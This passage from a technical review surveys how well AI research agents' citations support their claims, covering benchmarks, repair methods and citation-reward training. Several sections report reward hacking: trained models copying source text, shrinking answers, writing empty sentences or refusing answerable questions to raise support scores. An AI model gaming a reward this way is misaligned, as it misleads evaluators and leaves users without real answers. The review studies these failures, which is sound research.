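With 1,500 characters of text per paper, the model supported its claims equally well with either set of papers. A second judge rated support at 65% with the right papers and 61% with the found ones, so the match may not be exact. Its scores also rose with more text. These results are compatible with the search-depth test, in which support fell as models searched more, because Chaganti increased the text per source, not the amount of searching.

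Chaganti multiplies the share of supported claims by the share of right papers cited to get "trustworthy coverage". For found papers, this rose from 0.179 to 0.222 as the model saw more text, because more of the claims had support. Chaganti nevertheless describes it as staying near 0.22 regardless of the amount of text.

The experiment always showed the beginning of each paper, so the gain may come from reading past the abstract rather than from length alone. Nobody compared either judge with human readers on these claims. Showing the writer more text helped, but even in the best condition about 42% of the cited claims lacked support.

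### What three benchmarks count as support

Three benchmarks publish citation scores for commercial deep research agents, but they measure different things.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Age of the systems | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | The cited page gives enough evidence for the statement | April–May 2025 | Perplexity 90.2%, Grok 83.6%, Gemini 81.4%, OpenAI 78.0% |
| ReportBench | The statement is consistent with the cited source | July 2025 | OpenAI 78.9%, Gemini 72.9% |
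| DRACO | The report meets expert criteria for citing primary sources | Mid-2025 to early 2026 | 42.1–64.6% |

*DeepResearch Bench* leaves out uncited statements, so its 78.0% for OpenAI is more comparable to AI-Q's citation precision of 87.6% than to AI-Q's recall of 58.7%. On 100 statements that people had also labelled, the benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 96% of the "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. Perplexity's agent had the highest accuracy but averaged only 31 supported citations per report, compared with 111 for Gemini's agent.

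*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked the agents to write surveys of research fields. For each cited statement, GPT-4o found the most relevant passage in the source and judged whether the two were consistent. In one failure, OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al." with a method for training models to write database queries. The link led to a real paper on that method, but Kulkarni did not write it. Kulkarni had written a different paper on the same subject, which the report did not cite.

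The same test suggests that a longer process does not necessarily reduce support. OpenAI's agent, which ran on the model o3, scored 78.9%, while o3 on its own with ordinary search tools scored 31.4%. Li and colleagues suspect the agent has an additional writing stage. But they limited o3 on its own to five tool calls, so the gap may partly reflect how much research each system could do.

*DRACO* (2026) uses 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's research agent. Experts wrote roughly 39 criteria for each task, of which about five concern citations, mainly whether the report cites primary sources. A report could meet such a criterion by citing the right company filing and still misstate what the filing contains. Perplexity's best system got a weighted score of 64.6% on these criteria, which does not mean that 35.4% of its citations failed.

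Perplexity built the benchmark, and its own system ranks first. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, although the order of the leading systems was similar. Steel.dev, whose DRACO leaderboard was last updated in June 2026, also warns that the agent software, the model and the judge all affect each score.

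Newer results on DeepResearch Bench do not show whether citations have improved, because they are report-quality scores, and the scoring procedure removes citations before the judge reads the report. The score compares a report with a reference report, and 50 means the two are equally good. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 58.03 for their system, DuMate-DeepResearch, which they describe as the best so far. Gemini's agent scored 48.88 in 2025. TrajectoryKit could rank third among open-source systems on this score in May 2026 even though its citations supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed them.

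## Checking and repairing citations without retraining the model

The two changes to AI-Q altered only the instructions and inputs of its models. Other methods also avoid retraining. A system can choose its evidence before it writes, limit what it can cite while it writes, or check the finished answer and then replace a source or rewrite or delete a claim.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

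Most generators write a sentence and then add a citation number. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed that order:

1. The model copies out short extracts that bear on the question. A program looks for each extract in the documents and discards any it cannot find word for word.
2. The model sorts the extracts into groups, one for each planned sentence.
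3. The model writes one sentence from each group, and the extracts in the group become its citation.

They tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on answering questions and on summarising several news articles. For comparison, they ran the same model with ALCE's prompt, which has it write the answer and citations together and cite whole documents. The table shows the version that people evaluated, which merges the second and third steps. Its writing time is the sum of the two remaining steps.

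| | Questions: ALCE prompt | Questions: extracts first | Summaries: ALCE prompt | Summaries: extracts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported, judged by people | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Cited text per sentence, in tokens | 2,153 | 48 | 844 | 75 |
| Time for a person to check the text | 59 s | 35 s | 47 s | 22 s |
| Time to write the text | 6.7 s | 9.6 s | 9.2 s | 50.2 s |

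Choosing extracts first made checking faster in both tasks, but it improved support only in question answering. The model could still see the text around each extract and sometimes added details from it. Of the 109 sentences that failed, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the extract or in the next one.

The advantage on questions may be larger than seven points. The ALCE prompt left 26.9% of sentences without a citation, and its score of 87.6% cannot have counted those sentences as failures. But the questions favoured both methods. Slobodkin and colleagues took them from Liu and colleagues' search engine data and kept only those whose original answers had full support. The documents therefore contained enough evidence for an answer, and the test does not show how the method performs when every retrieved passage is relevant but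 none supports an answer.

Later methods also tie writing more closely to evidence. ReCLAIM, a 2025 method listed in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), alternates between references and claims. Giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of notes applies a similar idea to a research agent.

### Interfaces that return exact passages

Some companies build precise citations into their developer APIs. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic's Citations API, for example, returns references to the exact characters in the source document. A reader can go straight to the passage instead of searching a long page.

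Such a pointer consists of a document *D* and two positions, *i* and *j*. The interface can guarantee that the passage it shows is the text of *D* from *i* to *j*, and a program can confirm this by comparing characters. The guarantee does not cover whether the passage supports the claim, which a judge still has to decide.

An exact pointer for the claim that the Tarrow Bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day could lead to the museum's sentence about the opening date. It could also lead to the words "about 40,000 vehicles a day crossed the Tarrow Bridge" in the county survey but leave out the opening phrase, "During the August tunnel closure". The extract would then seem to support the claim, although the full sentence does not.

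In *Attribute First*, a fifth of the summary sentences lacked full support, even though the program had located each extract in the documents and only 1.5% of the sentences had no citation. Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a smaller model that could copy only word sequences present in the source. According to an NLI model, its extracts supported 64.4% of summary sentences. Extending each extract to the full sentence around it raised the figure to 80.1%, which means that many extracts had been too short.

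Exact pointers rule out invented quotations and save the reader time, but the quotation still has to be compared with the claim.

### Replacing the source

After the answer is written, a system has three ways to repair the traffic claim and its citation to the museum page.

| Repair | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the source | The same claim, cited to a traffic survey | A document that supports the claim |
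| Rewrite the claim | "The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1932", cited to the museum | A claim that the evidence supports and the reader still wants |
| Delete the claim | No traffic figure | A reliable verdict that support is missing |

CiteFix, the Amazon system from Maheshwari and colleagues, only replaces sources. It splits the answer at its citations, compares each fact with every retrieved document, and cites the documents with the highest scores. If the model originally gave a fact two citations, CiteFix also gives it two. One version uses this score:

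score = 0.8 × keyword overlap with the fact + 0.2 × relevance to the question

The table shows results for Model C, the main model in the test. Gains are relative to the model's original share of correctly cited facts, and 90% of facts took no longer than the time shown.

| How CiteFix chooses a document | Gain in correctly cited facts | Time per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 12.0% | 0.014 s |
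| Keywords and relevance to the question | 13.6% | 0.015 s |
| BERTScore | 3.2% | 0.389 s |
| BERTScore after training for this task | 13.7% | 0.389 s |
| A language model | 7.0% | 1.586 s |

The slowest method did worse than counting shared keywords. Training made a large difference to BERTScore. The training data included similar documents that lacked the fact, and documents of this kind also helped Qiu and colleagues' judges.

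The trained version raised the share of questions that met all of Amazon's quality criteria by 15.8%. The test had only 50 questions, and most of the reported changes are close to multiples of 1/38, which would fit a rise from 38 acceptable answers to 44. A corrector can also replace good citations. For Model B, which already cited well, the method that combined keywords and relevance lowered the same measure from 21% above Model C's baseline to 10.5% above it, which by the same arithmetic would be a fall from 46 answers to 42.

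CiteFix also has no minimum score, so it assigns a source to a claim even if none of the documents supports it. Changing the citation cannot fix a fact that is in none of the retrieved documents, and such facts made up two-thirds of Model C's unverifiable facts after the repair, compared with 19% before.

### Rewriting or deleting the claim

RARR (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), an early Google system, searches for evidence after a model has written an answer, and can then edit that answer. It uses a language model to turn the answer into questions, searches the web for each one, and keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract. The language model then checks whether the extract and the answer agree on that question and, if they disagree, makes a small edit to the answer. The system rejects very large edits and selects up to five extracts as sources.

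People judged what share of sentences had full support before and after the edits.

| Text | Before editing | After editing | Answers that kept their original intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

The "before" figures already include the evidence that RARR found, so the gains come from the edits. Even after editing, most sentences lacked full support, partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no source. EFEC, an earlier editing system, reached 48.3% on the factual answers, but it preserved the original intent of only 16% of them and often reduced several sentences to one. Studies of repairs should therefore also measure what the answer loses.

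Edits can introduce errors too. RARR changed a correct statement that a television series aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992, replacing NBC with MeTV because it had found a page about watching the series on MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a 540-billion-parameter model writes the questions, checks each piece of evidence and makes each edit in separate steps.

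Deleting unsupported statements is simpler but can remove a lot of content. In SourceCheckup's first evaluation, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with retrieval lacked support, and nearly half of its responses had at least one such statement. Deletion would remove all of these statements even if the judge made no mistakes.

A strict judge would remove much more. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to assess citations in computer science papers. It accepted no wrong citations, but only 16–17% of the correct ones when given abstracts and 36–38% when given full papers. A filter based on its verdicts would discard at least 62% of the correct citations. GPT-4o was too lenient at TREC, so a judge's strictness on one task does not reliably predict how many good claims it will remove on another.

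### When a better source leaves the claim unchanged

Suppose a model writes from memory that the Tarrow Bridge opened in 1932 and cites a walking guide that gives no date. CiteFix might replace the guide with a museum page that gives the year. The citation would then support the claim, but the claim would still be post-rationalised, because the model did not get it from the museum page.

The museum page supports the opening date wherever the model got it, so a reader who wants to confirm the date has little reason to care about its origin. A claim's origin matters more when sources disagree, because a search for support can miss the evidence against the claim.

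In an example from Gao and colleagues, an answer states that California produces the most peaches of any US state. When the system searched with that sentence, it found an article that supports the claim, so a citation checker would pass the citation. When it searched with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", it found a newer article that named South Carolina. *MedCite* (2025), a system for medical answers, has a similar weakness in one of its prompts, which instructs a model to find documents that support a finished statement but not to look for ones that contradict it.

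An agreeing source may prove little, because a system that searches until it finds agreement will often succeed even when almost every page disagrees. Suppose 50 pages give the bridge's opening year and each has an independent 2% chance of giving 1934 by mistake. The probability that at least one page gives 1934 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

A citation can also mislead readers who use it to learn how the system reached its answer. A doctor might see a citation to a current guideline and assume that the advice came from it. If the advice came from the model's memory instead, the model may repeat it after the guideline changes. Finding a better source does not fix this, but rewriting the claim from the source can.

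### Citing while writing or afterwards

Saxena and colleagues compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add citations to a finished draft, and reported a trade-off between correctness and coverage. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for almost all the methods. "Correctness" combines precision and recall against a reference list of citations, and "coverage" is meant to measure how many reference citations appear in the response. The table compares the two basic methods that use retrieval.

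| Dataset | Correctness: while writing | Correctness: afterwards | Coverage: while writing | Coverage: afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions) | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage than citing while writing on every dataset, but it clearly lowered correctness only on LongBench-Cite and FEVER. The trade-off was sharpest between the more elaborate methods on FEVER, where citing while writing had 93.7% correctness and 27.2% coverage, and citing afterwards had 76.6% correctness and 74.4% coverage. On ALCE, the more elaborate method that cited afterwards scored higher on both measures.

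Neither measure tests support directly, since a citation to an equally good source outside the reference list counts as wrong. The meaning of coverage is also unclear. The paper defines it in almost the same words as recall, yet on FEVER the elaborate method that cited while writing had a recall of 88.1% and a coverage of 27.2%.

In the more relevant human evaluation, two annotators found that the sources backed every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written alongside the text. These averages pool different methods and datasets, so the timing of the citations may not explain the difference. Neither approach was consistently faster. On ALCE, the basic method took 6.5 seconds when it cited while writing and 9.1 seconds when it cited afterwards, but the elaborate methods took 17.2 seconds when citing while writing and 6.1 seconds when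 citing afterwards.

### Checking every claim before showing the answer

*An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a verifier that labels every statement in an answer. Fixed rules flag missing sources, as well as gene or pathway identifiers that do not appear in the evidence. A language model reviews the same statements, and a statement fails if either check rejects it. The whole answer fails if at least 30% of its statements are unsupported, so an answer with two unsupported statements out of ten can still pass if the language model's overall verdict is favourable.

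*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such a check makes mistakes. The system splits a draft into single facts and retrieves seven passages from medical guidelines for each one. GPT-4o then marks each fact true or false. The system rewrites false facts and rechecks them for up to three rounds, then builds the final answer from the results.

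On 50 questions about prostate cancer, the results for every 100 facts were roughly as follows:

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true |
|---|---|---|
| False according to medical reviewers | 6 | 2 |
| True according to medical reviewers | 3 | 89 |

If the system had deleted every flagged fact, the share of false facts would have fallen from 8% to about 2%, but about 3% of the true facts would also have been deleted. These figures are optimistic, because Vladika and colleagues used the same questions to choose their prompts. On three other sets of questions, the system wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of true facts but caught only 46–52% of the false ones.

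The system rewrites the facts it flags, so flagging a true claim by mistake does not necessarily remove it. But in real cases from a hospital's tumour board, rewriting made 17% of the wrongly flagged true facts false. Half of the answers in that set improved and 7.5% got worse. In the other three sets, 8–20% improved and up to 8% got worse. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer, which makes it slower and more expensive.

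A fact that passes this check can still end up with the wrong citation, because checking whether the guidelines confirm or contradict a fact is a separate task from choosing which passage to show the reader. When Vladika and colleagues tested GPT-4o on choosing the passage, its first choice was correct 75% of the time, and the correct passage was among its top three 91.9% of the time. Showing all three would include the correct passage more often, but the reader would have to work out which one supports the claim.

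## Whether training for claim-level support reduces the failure

Training is meant to change how the model writes and cites, whereas checks and repairs correct one answer at a time. Two early systems, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), were trained to give evidence using people's comparisons of pairs of their answers. Human judging is slow and expensive, so most later methods use a program to score the answers.

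### Examples, preferences and rewards

Training usually starts with supervised examples, in which the model learns to reproduce answers that already have good citations. This step alone can greatly improve citation scores. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) reports citation F1 scores on LongBench-Cite, a test of cited answers about long documents. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7 out of 100 with one worked example in its prompt. LongCite-8B, a version trained on a large collection of cited answers, scored 72.0, above GPT-4o's 65.6.

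Preference training uses two answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. The answers can be identical except for their citations. For example, both might state that the Tarrow Bridge opened in 1932, but one cites the museum page and the other cites a walking guide that gives no date.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores each one (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A single score for a long answer gives little information about which sentence or citation to change, so many researchers score each claim or citation separately.

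Huang and colleagues did this in 2024 with LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that rarely cited anything even when its prompt included examples. They first trained it to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, then rewarded it as follows:

- +0.2 for each expected fact in the answer, and −0.2 for each one missing
- +0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support, and −0.2 for each other sentence
- +0.2 for each citation that contributes support, and −0.2 for each other citation

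In the four-sentence answer about the Tarrow Bridge that illustrated citation recall and precision, three sentences and four of the six citations pass, so the citation rewards add up to 0.2 × (3 − 1) + 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 0.8. Deleting the unsupported sentence, that the bridge is the longest in the county, raises the total to 1.2. If that fact is on the list of expected facts, however, deleting it also lowers the correctness reward by 0.4, which cancels the gain. The correctness reward therefore discourages the model from improving its citation score by leaving out expected facts.

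Huang and colleagues used these rewards to select training data. They had the model generate several versions of each sentence, kept the best-scoring ones, and trained it on the resulting answers. They also used the rewards in reinforcement learning, attaching each one to the end of the sentence or citation that earned it. Using both methods in turn worked best. Averaged over all the measures, the trained model beat ChatGPT by 4.0%, 0.9% and 10.6% on the three ALCE datasets. Separate rewards also worked better than a single total reward for each answer in almost every comparison.

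Citation recall and precision generally rose, and correctness mostly held steady or improved. But the reward used the same NLI model as the final evaluation, so some of the gain could come from sentences that the model wrongly accepts.

### Using the model's own probabilities

Chuang and colleagues avoid an outside judge in training. For each sentence, they compare how likely the model is to write it when it sees only the cited text and when it sees everything except the cited text:

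reward = log *p*(sentence | only the cited text) − log *p*(sentence | everything except the cited text)

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of writing that the bridge opened in 1932 when it sees only the museum's sentence, and a 5% chance when it sees everything except that sentence. The reward is log(0.30 ÷ 0.05), or about 1.8. If another page also gives the date, removing the museum's sentence hardly changes the probability, and the reward is close to zero even though the citation supports the claim.

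Before any training with the reward, LongCite-8B wrote an answer, proposed up to ten sets of citations for each statement, and kept the set with the highest reward. The model was then trained on about 2,000 questions to prefer the answers with the improved citations over its original ones.

| Version | Citation F1 | Cited text per citation, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, in their own run | 73.8 | 83.5 |
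| Choosing among proposed citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Both | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The improved citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so the model could have learned simply to cite more text. To discourage this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to shorter originals. Citations still grew by about a quarter after preference training, but precision rose on all five datasets in the benchmark, so longer citations don't explain the whole gain. The gains are more convincing because GPT-4o, which scored the results, had no part in the reward.

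However, the reward measures whether a source influences a sentence, so citing the page that calls the Tarrow Bridge "the busiest crossing on the river" could earn a high reward for a traffic figure the page never gives. When it chooses citations, the method, like CiteFix, cannot repair a claim that none of the documents supports.

### Citation rewards in research agents

Deep research agents also have to find their sources, and recent projects reward them for several things at once. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent first released in November 2025 and built on the open model Qwen3-8B. The agent first learned by imitating 16,000 examples of research by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it mainly for meeting a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A language model wrote the criteria from search results and added new ones as the agent's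 answers changed. The agent also received smaller rewards for formatting, searching and citations.

DeepRubric, an agent from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (June 2026), uses the same base model and a similar mix of rewards. They built its training questions and criteria together from collected evidence, so that each factual criterion had supporting documents. They report citation scores for both agents on 100 questions about scientific literature. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used to train either agent.

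| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| DeepRubric after imitation | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric after 140 steps of reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
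| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4% | 81.2% |

Both agents improved greatly, but the citation reward may not be the reason. Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and the branches performed comparably. They conclude that the gains come from the rubric reward. Overall performance combines citations with other qualities, though, so the citation reward may still have affected citations. In the main run, they used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps.

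Ai2 ScholarQA has the best scores in the table without this kind of training. It uses a version of Claude Sonnet to run a fixed sequence of steps for reviewing scientific papers. A well-designed pipeline can therefore match a specially trained agent on this task, though this pipeline uses a much more capable model than the agent does.

Shao and colleagues also tested DR Tulu in a new field, using 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants. It clearly beat untrained Qwen3-8B on the share of cited claims that their sources fully supported, and was competitive with much larger commercial systems.

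**CaRR.** Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, introduced a reward called CaRR in January 2026 for agents that answer difficult questions with several steps. Suppose the question is who designed the bridge that replaced a ferry in the town where a certain poet was born. The agent has to identify the town, the bridge and the engineer, and CaRR turns the question into three statements:

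1. The poet was born in the town.
2. The bridge replaced a ferry in that town.
3. The engineer designed the bridge.

A statement counts if the agent names everything in it, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the final answer. If the pages support statements 1 and 3 but not 2, only statement 3 counts, because nothing connects the town to the bridge, so the CaRR score is 1/3. The agent gets no reward for a wrong final answer. If the answer is correct, the score determines up to 30% of the reward.

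Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on questions that all three had answered correctly. The questions contained an average of 10.1 statements each.

| Version | Statements with everything named | Of those, supported by the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 6.2 (78%) |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 7.5 | 5.3 (71%) |
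| Rewarded with CaRR as well | 8.2 | 6.6 (80%) |

Training on correct answers alone made support worse, because the agent learned to take shortcuts and leave parts of the question unchecked. CaRR reversed that decline, but support was only slightly better than before reinforcement learning. People checked 164 of the judge's support verdicts and agreed with 95.1%, though all 164 concerned the agent before reinforcement learning.

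The ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, do not isolate the effect of the citation check. Zhang and colleagues removed the requirements to name everything and to form a connected chain, each in a separate test, and varied the weight of the whole CaRR score. Each variant therefore either kept the citation check or dropped it along with all the other checks.

CaRR also pools all the cited pages before it checks a statement, so an agent can earn full credit even if every citation is attached to the wrong sentence. It doesn't check claims beyond the question's statements. CaRR therefore rewards finding evidence more than placing citations correctly.

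### What a lenient judge rewards

DeepRubric does check each claim against its own citations, but this check counts for little in the total reward:

total = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

citations = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × citation format

Support therefore accounts for 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of the total. A report could earn another 12% even if its citations supported none of its claims. It would get 8% for citing enough real search results, attaching them to meaningful text and spreading them through the report, and 4% for including citations at all.

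The judge's instructions are also lenient, defining a statement as "fully supported" when the source supports "most information" in it. Suppose the agent writes, "The Tarrow Bridge opened on 14 May 1932, replaced a ferry and carries 40,000 vehicles a day," and cites the museum page, which supports everything except the traffic figure. The judge could give full credit, and the agent would then gain nothing by removing the figure or finding a source for it.

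A statement can receive partial credit even if the source contradicts a small part of it, such as an opening year. The judge gives such a statement 0.5 for recall, and the citation gets 1 for precision if the source supports some of the statement's key points. The F1 for that claim is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67 out of a possible 1.

The agent learns from the instructions that support for most of a sentence is enough, which is how one unsupported detail ends up beside several supported ones. The instructions also describe fully supported statements as almost identical to the source text, which gives the agent an incentive to copy. The agent's high citation scores do not show how strongly it responded to these incentives.

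Three human raters compared reports from DeepRubric and DR Tulu on 30 questions. By majority vote, they preferred DeepRubric's factual support in 15 pairs and DR Tulu's in 7, with 8 ties. They preferred DeepRubric's citation quality in 11 pairs and DR Tulu's in 7, with 12 ties. The comparison suggests that DeepRubric is the better of the two trained agents, but it does not measure how much training reduced unsupported citations in either.

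### Why rewarding support encourages copying

A model can also raise its support score by copying sentences from its sources. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much this matters. The answers in the study have no citation markers, and a checker compares each sentence with all the supplied passages. The study therefore tests whether the passages support what the model writes, but not whether the model cites the right passage.

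Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and authored otherwise. In human labels for 131,087 sentences from an existing dataset, 12.2% of authored sentences had errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

If the reward is the share of supported sentences, it can be written as:

reward = *a* + *ρ* × (*c* − *a*)

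Here *a* is the support rate of authored sentences, *c* is the support rate of copied sentences, and *ρ* is the share of sentences that the model copied. On ASQA, the checker accepted 84.7% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B authored and 95.8% of those it copied. If the model copied 70% of its sentences instead of 40%, the reward would rise from 89.1% to 92.5%, even though the sentences it authored would be no more reliable.

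Pham and colleagues then trained the model on this reward with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They also tested two common safeguards, a KL penalty for drifting too far from the original model and a penalty for copying. The table gives the results on ASQA.

| Training | Support reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Expected answers included |
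|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Preference training | 94.6% | 53.4% | 55.7 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

With GRPO alone, the model's score was nearly perfect, but its answers shrank to about 14 words and included far fewer of the expected facts. Llama-3.1-8B raised its score differently, by writing sentences such as "A film was made." It scored 99.8% for support but included only 0.5% of the expected facts.

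Preference training also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs of answers with nearly equal amounts of copied text, copying still increased, but by less.

Copying can be useful when a lawyer or historian needs a correctly cited quotation, and Pham and colleagues note that ordinary support rewards already suit such uses. But copying works badly when the answer has to combine several sources or explain something that no passage states directly. It can also mislead if the model leaves out nearby words that qualify the copied text, such as the words in the Tarrow Bridge survey that limit the text to the August tunnel closure.

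Shao and colleagues anticipated the problem in DR Tulu. Their system can add negative criteria during training when it detects unwanted behaviour, such as an agent copying retrieved text to raise its citation precision.

### Rewarding only what the model writes itself

GRPO reinforces or discourages every sentence in an answer equally, based on the answer's overall score. Suppose the score is the fraction of sentences that are supported. One answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied from a source, and scores 1. Another has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and scores 2/3. Training on these two answers makes the copied sentence more likely and the two supported sentences in the second answer less likely.

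Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets no credit if the model copied it. It also gets none if the checker would accept it from the question alone, which excludes empty statements such as "The bridge carries traffic" in reply to a question about the bridge's traffic. For the remaining sentences, the credit depends on *p*, the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence:

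credit = max(0, 1 − ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5)

The credit is 0 when *p* is 0.5 or less, about 0.26 when *p* is 0.6, and about 0.85 when *p* is 0.9. ASC makes a sentence more likely only if its credit is above the average for all sentences in the eight answers sampled for that question, so a copied, empty or unsupported sentence never benefits from the good sentences around it.

The study trained four models on two datasets and tested each one on those datasets and three others. A separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, decided whether the passages supported each authored sentence, and another checker counted the supported ones. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

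| Model | Authored sentences without support, before → after | Supported authored sentences per answer, before → after | Questions declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 4.3% → 2.5% |

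The error rate fell by a median of 38% across the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The median fall was also 38% on the three datasets left out of training, compared with 32% on the two used in training, so the improvement carried over to new questions. The error rate excludes copied sentences, but when Pham and colleagues included them, the share of unsupported sentences still fell in 18 of the 20 combinations.

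Human annotators found a smaller improvement than Gemma did. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a dataset that asks for explanations, two annotators labelled one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version. They judged 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a fall of about a quarter. By Gemma's labels, the unsupported rate on the same dataset fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, or by 38%. Gemma's labels may therefore overstate the improvement, though they show the right direction.

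The answers stayed about as useful as the original model's. Two LLM judges rated the two sets roughly equal. Human annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and called the rest ties. On ASQA, the share of expected answers that the responses included changed by less than one percentage point for each model.

Removing either test for earning credit made the results worse. When Pham and colleagues removed the copying test for Qwen3.5-9B, the share of copied words rose from 22% to 33%, above the original model's 28%. When they removed the test for empty statements, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

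ASC looks only for matching words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own sentence. Such near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations, which suggests that the models did not exploit this gap. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters. Most of the competing methods had a single training run each, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Shorter answers and refusals

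A model can lower its error rate by leaving out the claims it is most likely to get wrong. For Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO with a KL penalty cut the average error rate to 3.1%, compared with 5.4% for ASC. But the GRPO model was less useful, because it declined 44% of questions and its answers were 43% shorter on average.

Refusals can raise the score directly if the checker accepts them as supported. With the copying penalty, Qwen3.5-9B refused to answer most ASQA questions and still earned a support reward of 92.0%, so the checker must have accepted most of its refusals. Across all four models and five datasets, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages answered at least in part.

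A model should decline to answer when the passages cover the subject but lack the answer. Gemma classified 85.4% of the original models' refusals as cases where the passages lacked the answer. ASC gives refusals no credit, and the models trained with it answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined. On those questions, Gemma rated the ASC answer above the refusal in only 32.3% of comparisons, counting each tie as half.

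ASC makes the model more reliable when it has evidence, but also more likely to answer when it does not. The second effect is ASC's most serious weakness for the problem of relevant but unsupporting citations. A model is most likely to write a plausible claim and attach a source that does not support it when the only passages available are related to the question but do not answer it.

Training can reward refusals explicitly. Trust-Align, a 2025 method from Song and colleagues, uses preferences to train models to base their answers on the documents and to refuse when the documents are insufficient. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a similar goal to ASC in later work.

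If every refusal is rewarded, the model can decline every question, and if none is, it learns to answer them all. The reward therefore needs a reliable judgment of whether the passages contain enough evidence, which is hard when they are closely related to the question but don't quite answer it. Training on examples of refusals may not be enough either, since the model that Joren and colleagues trained this way still often answered wrongly.

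### How far the failure has fallen

The next table gives the main results as failure rates, with the model before reinforcement learning as the baseline. It omits SelfCite because that paper's result is an F1 score, which does not give the share of citations that fail.

| Method | What counts as a failure | Before | After | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps | A citation that fails the precision check | 34.7% | 9.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
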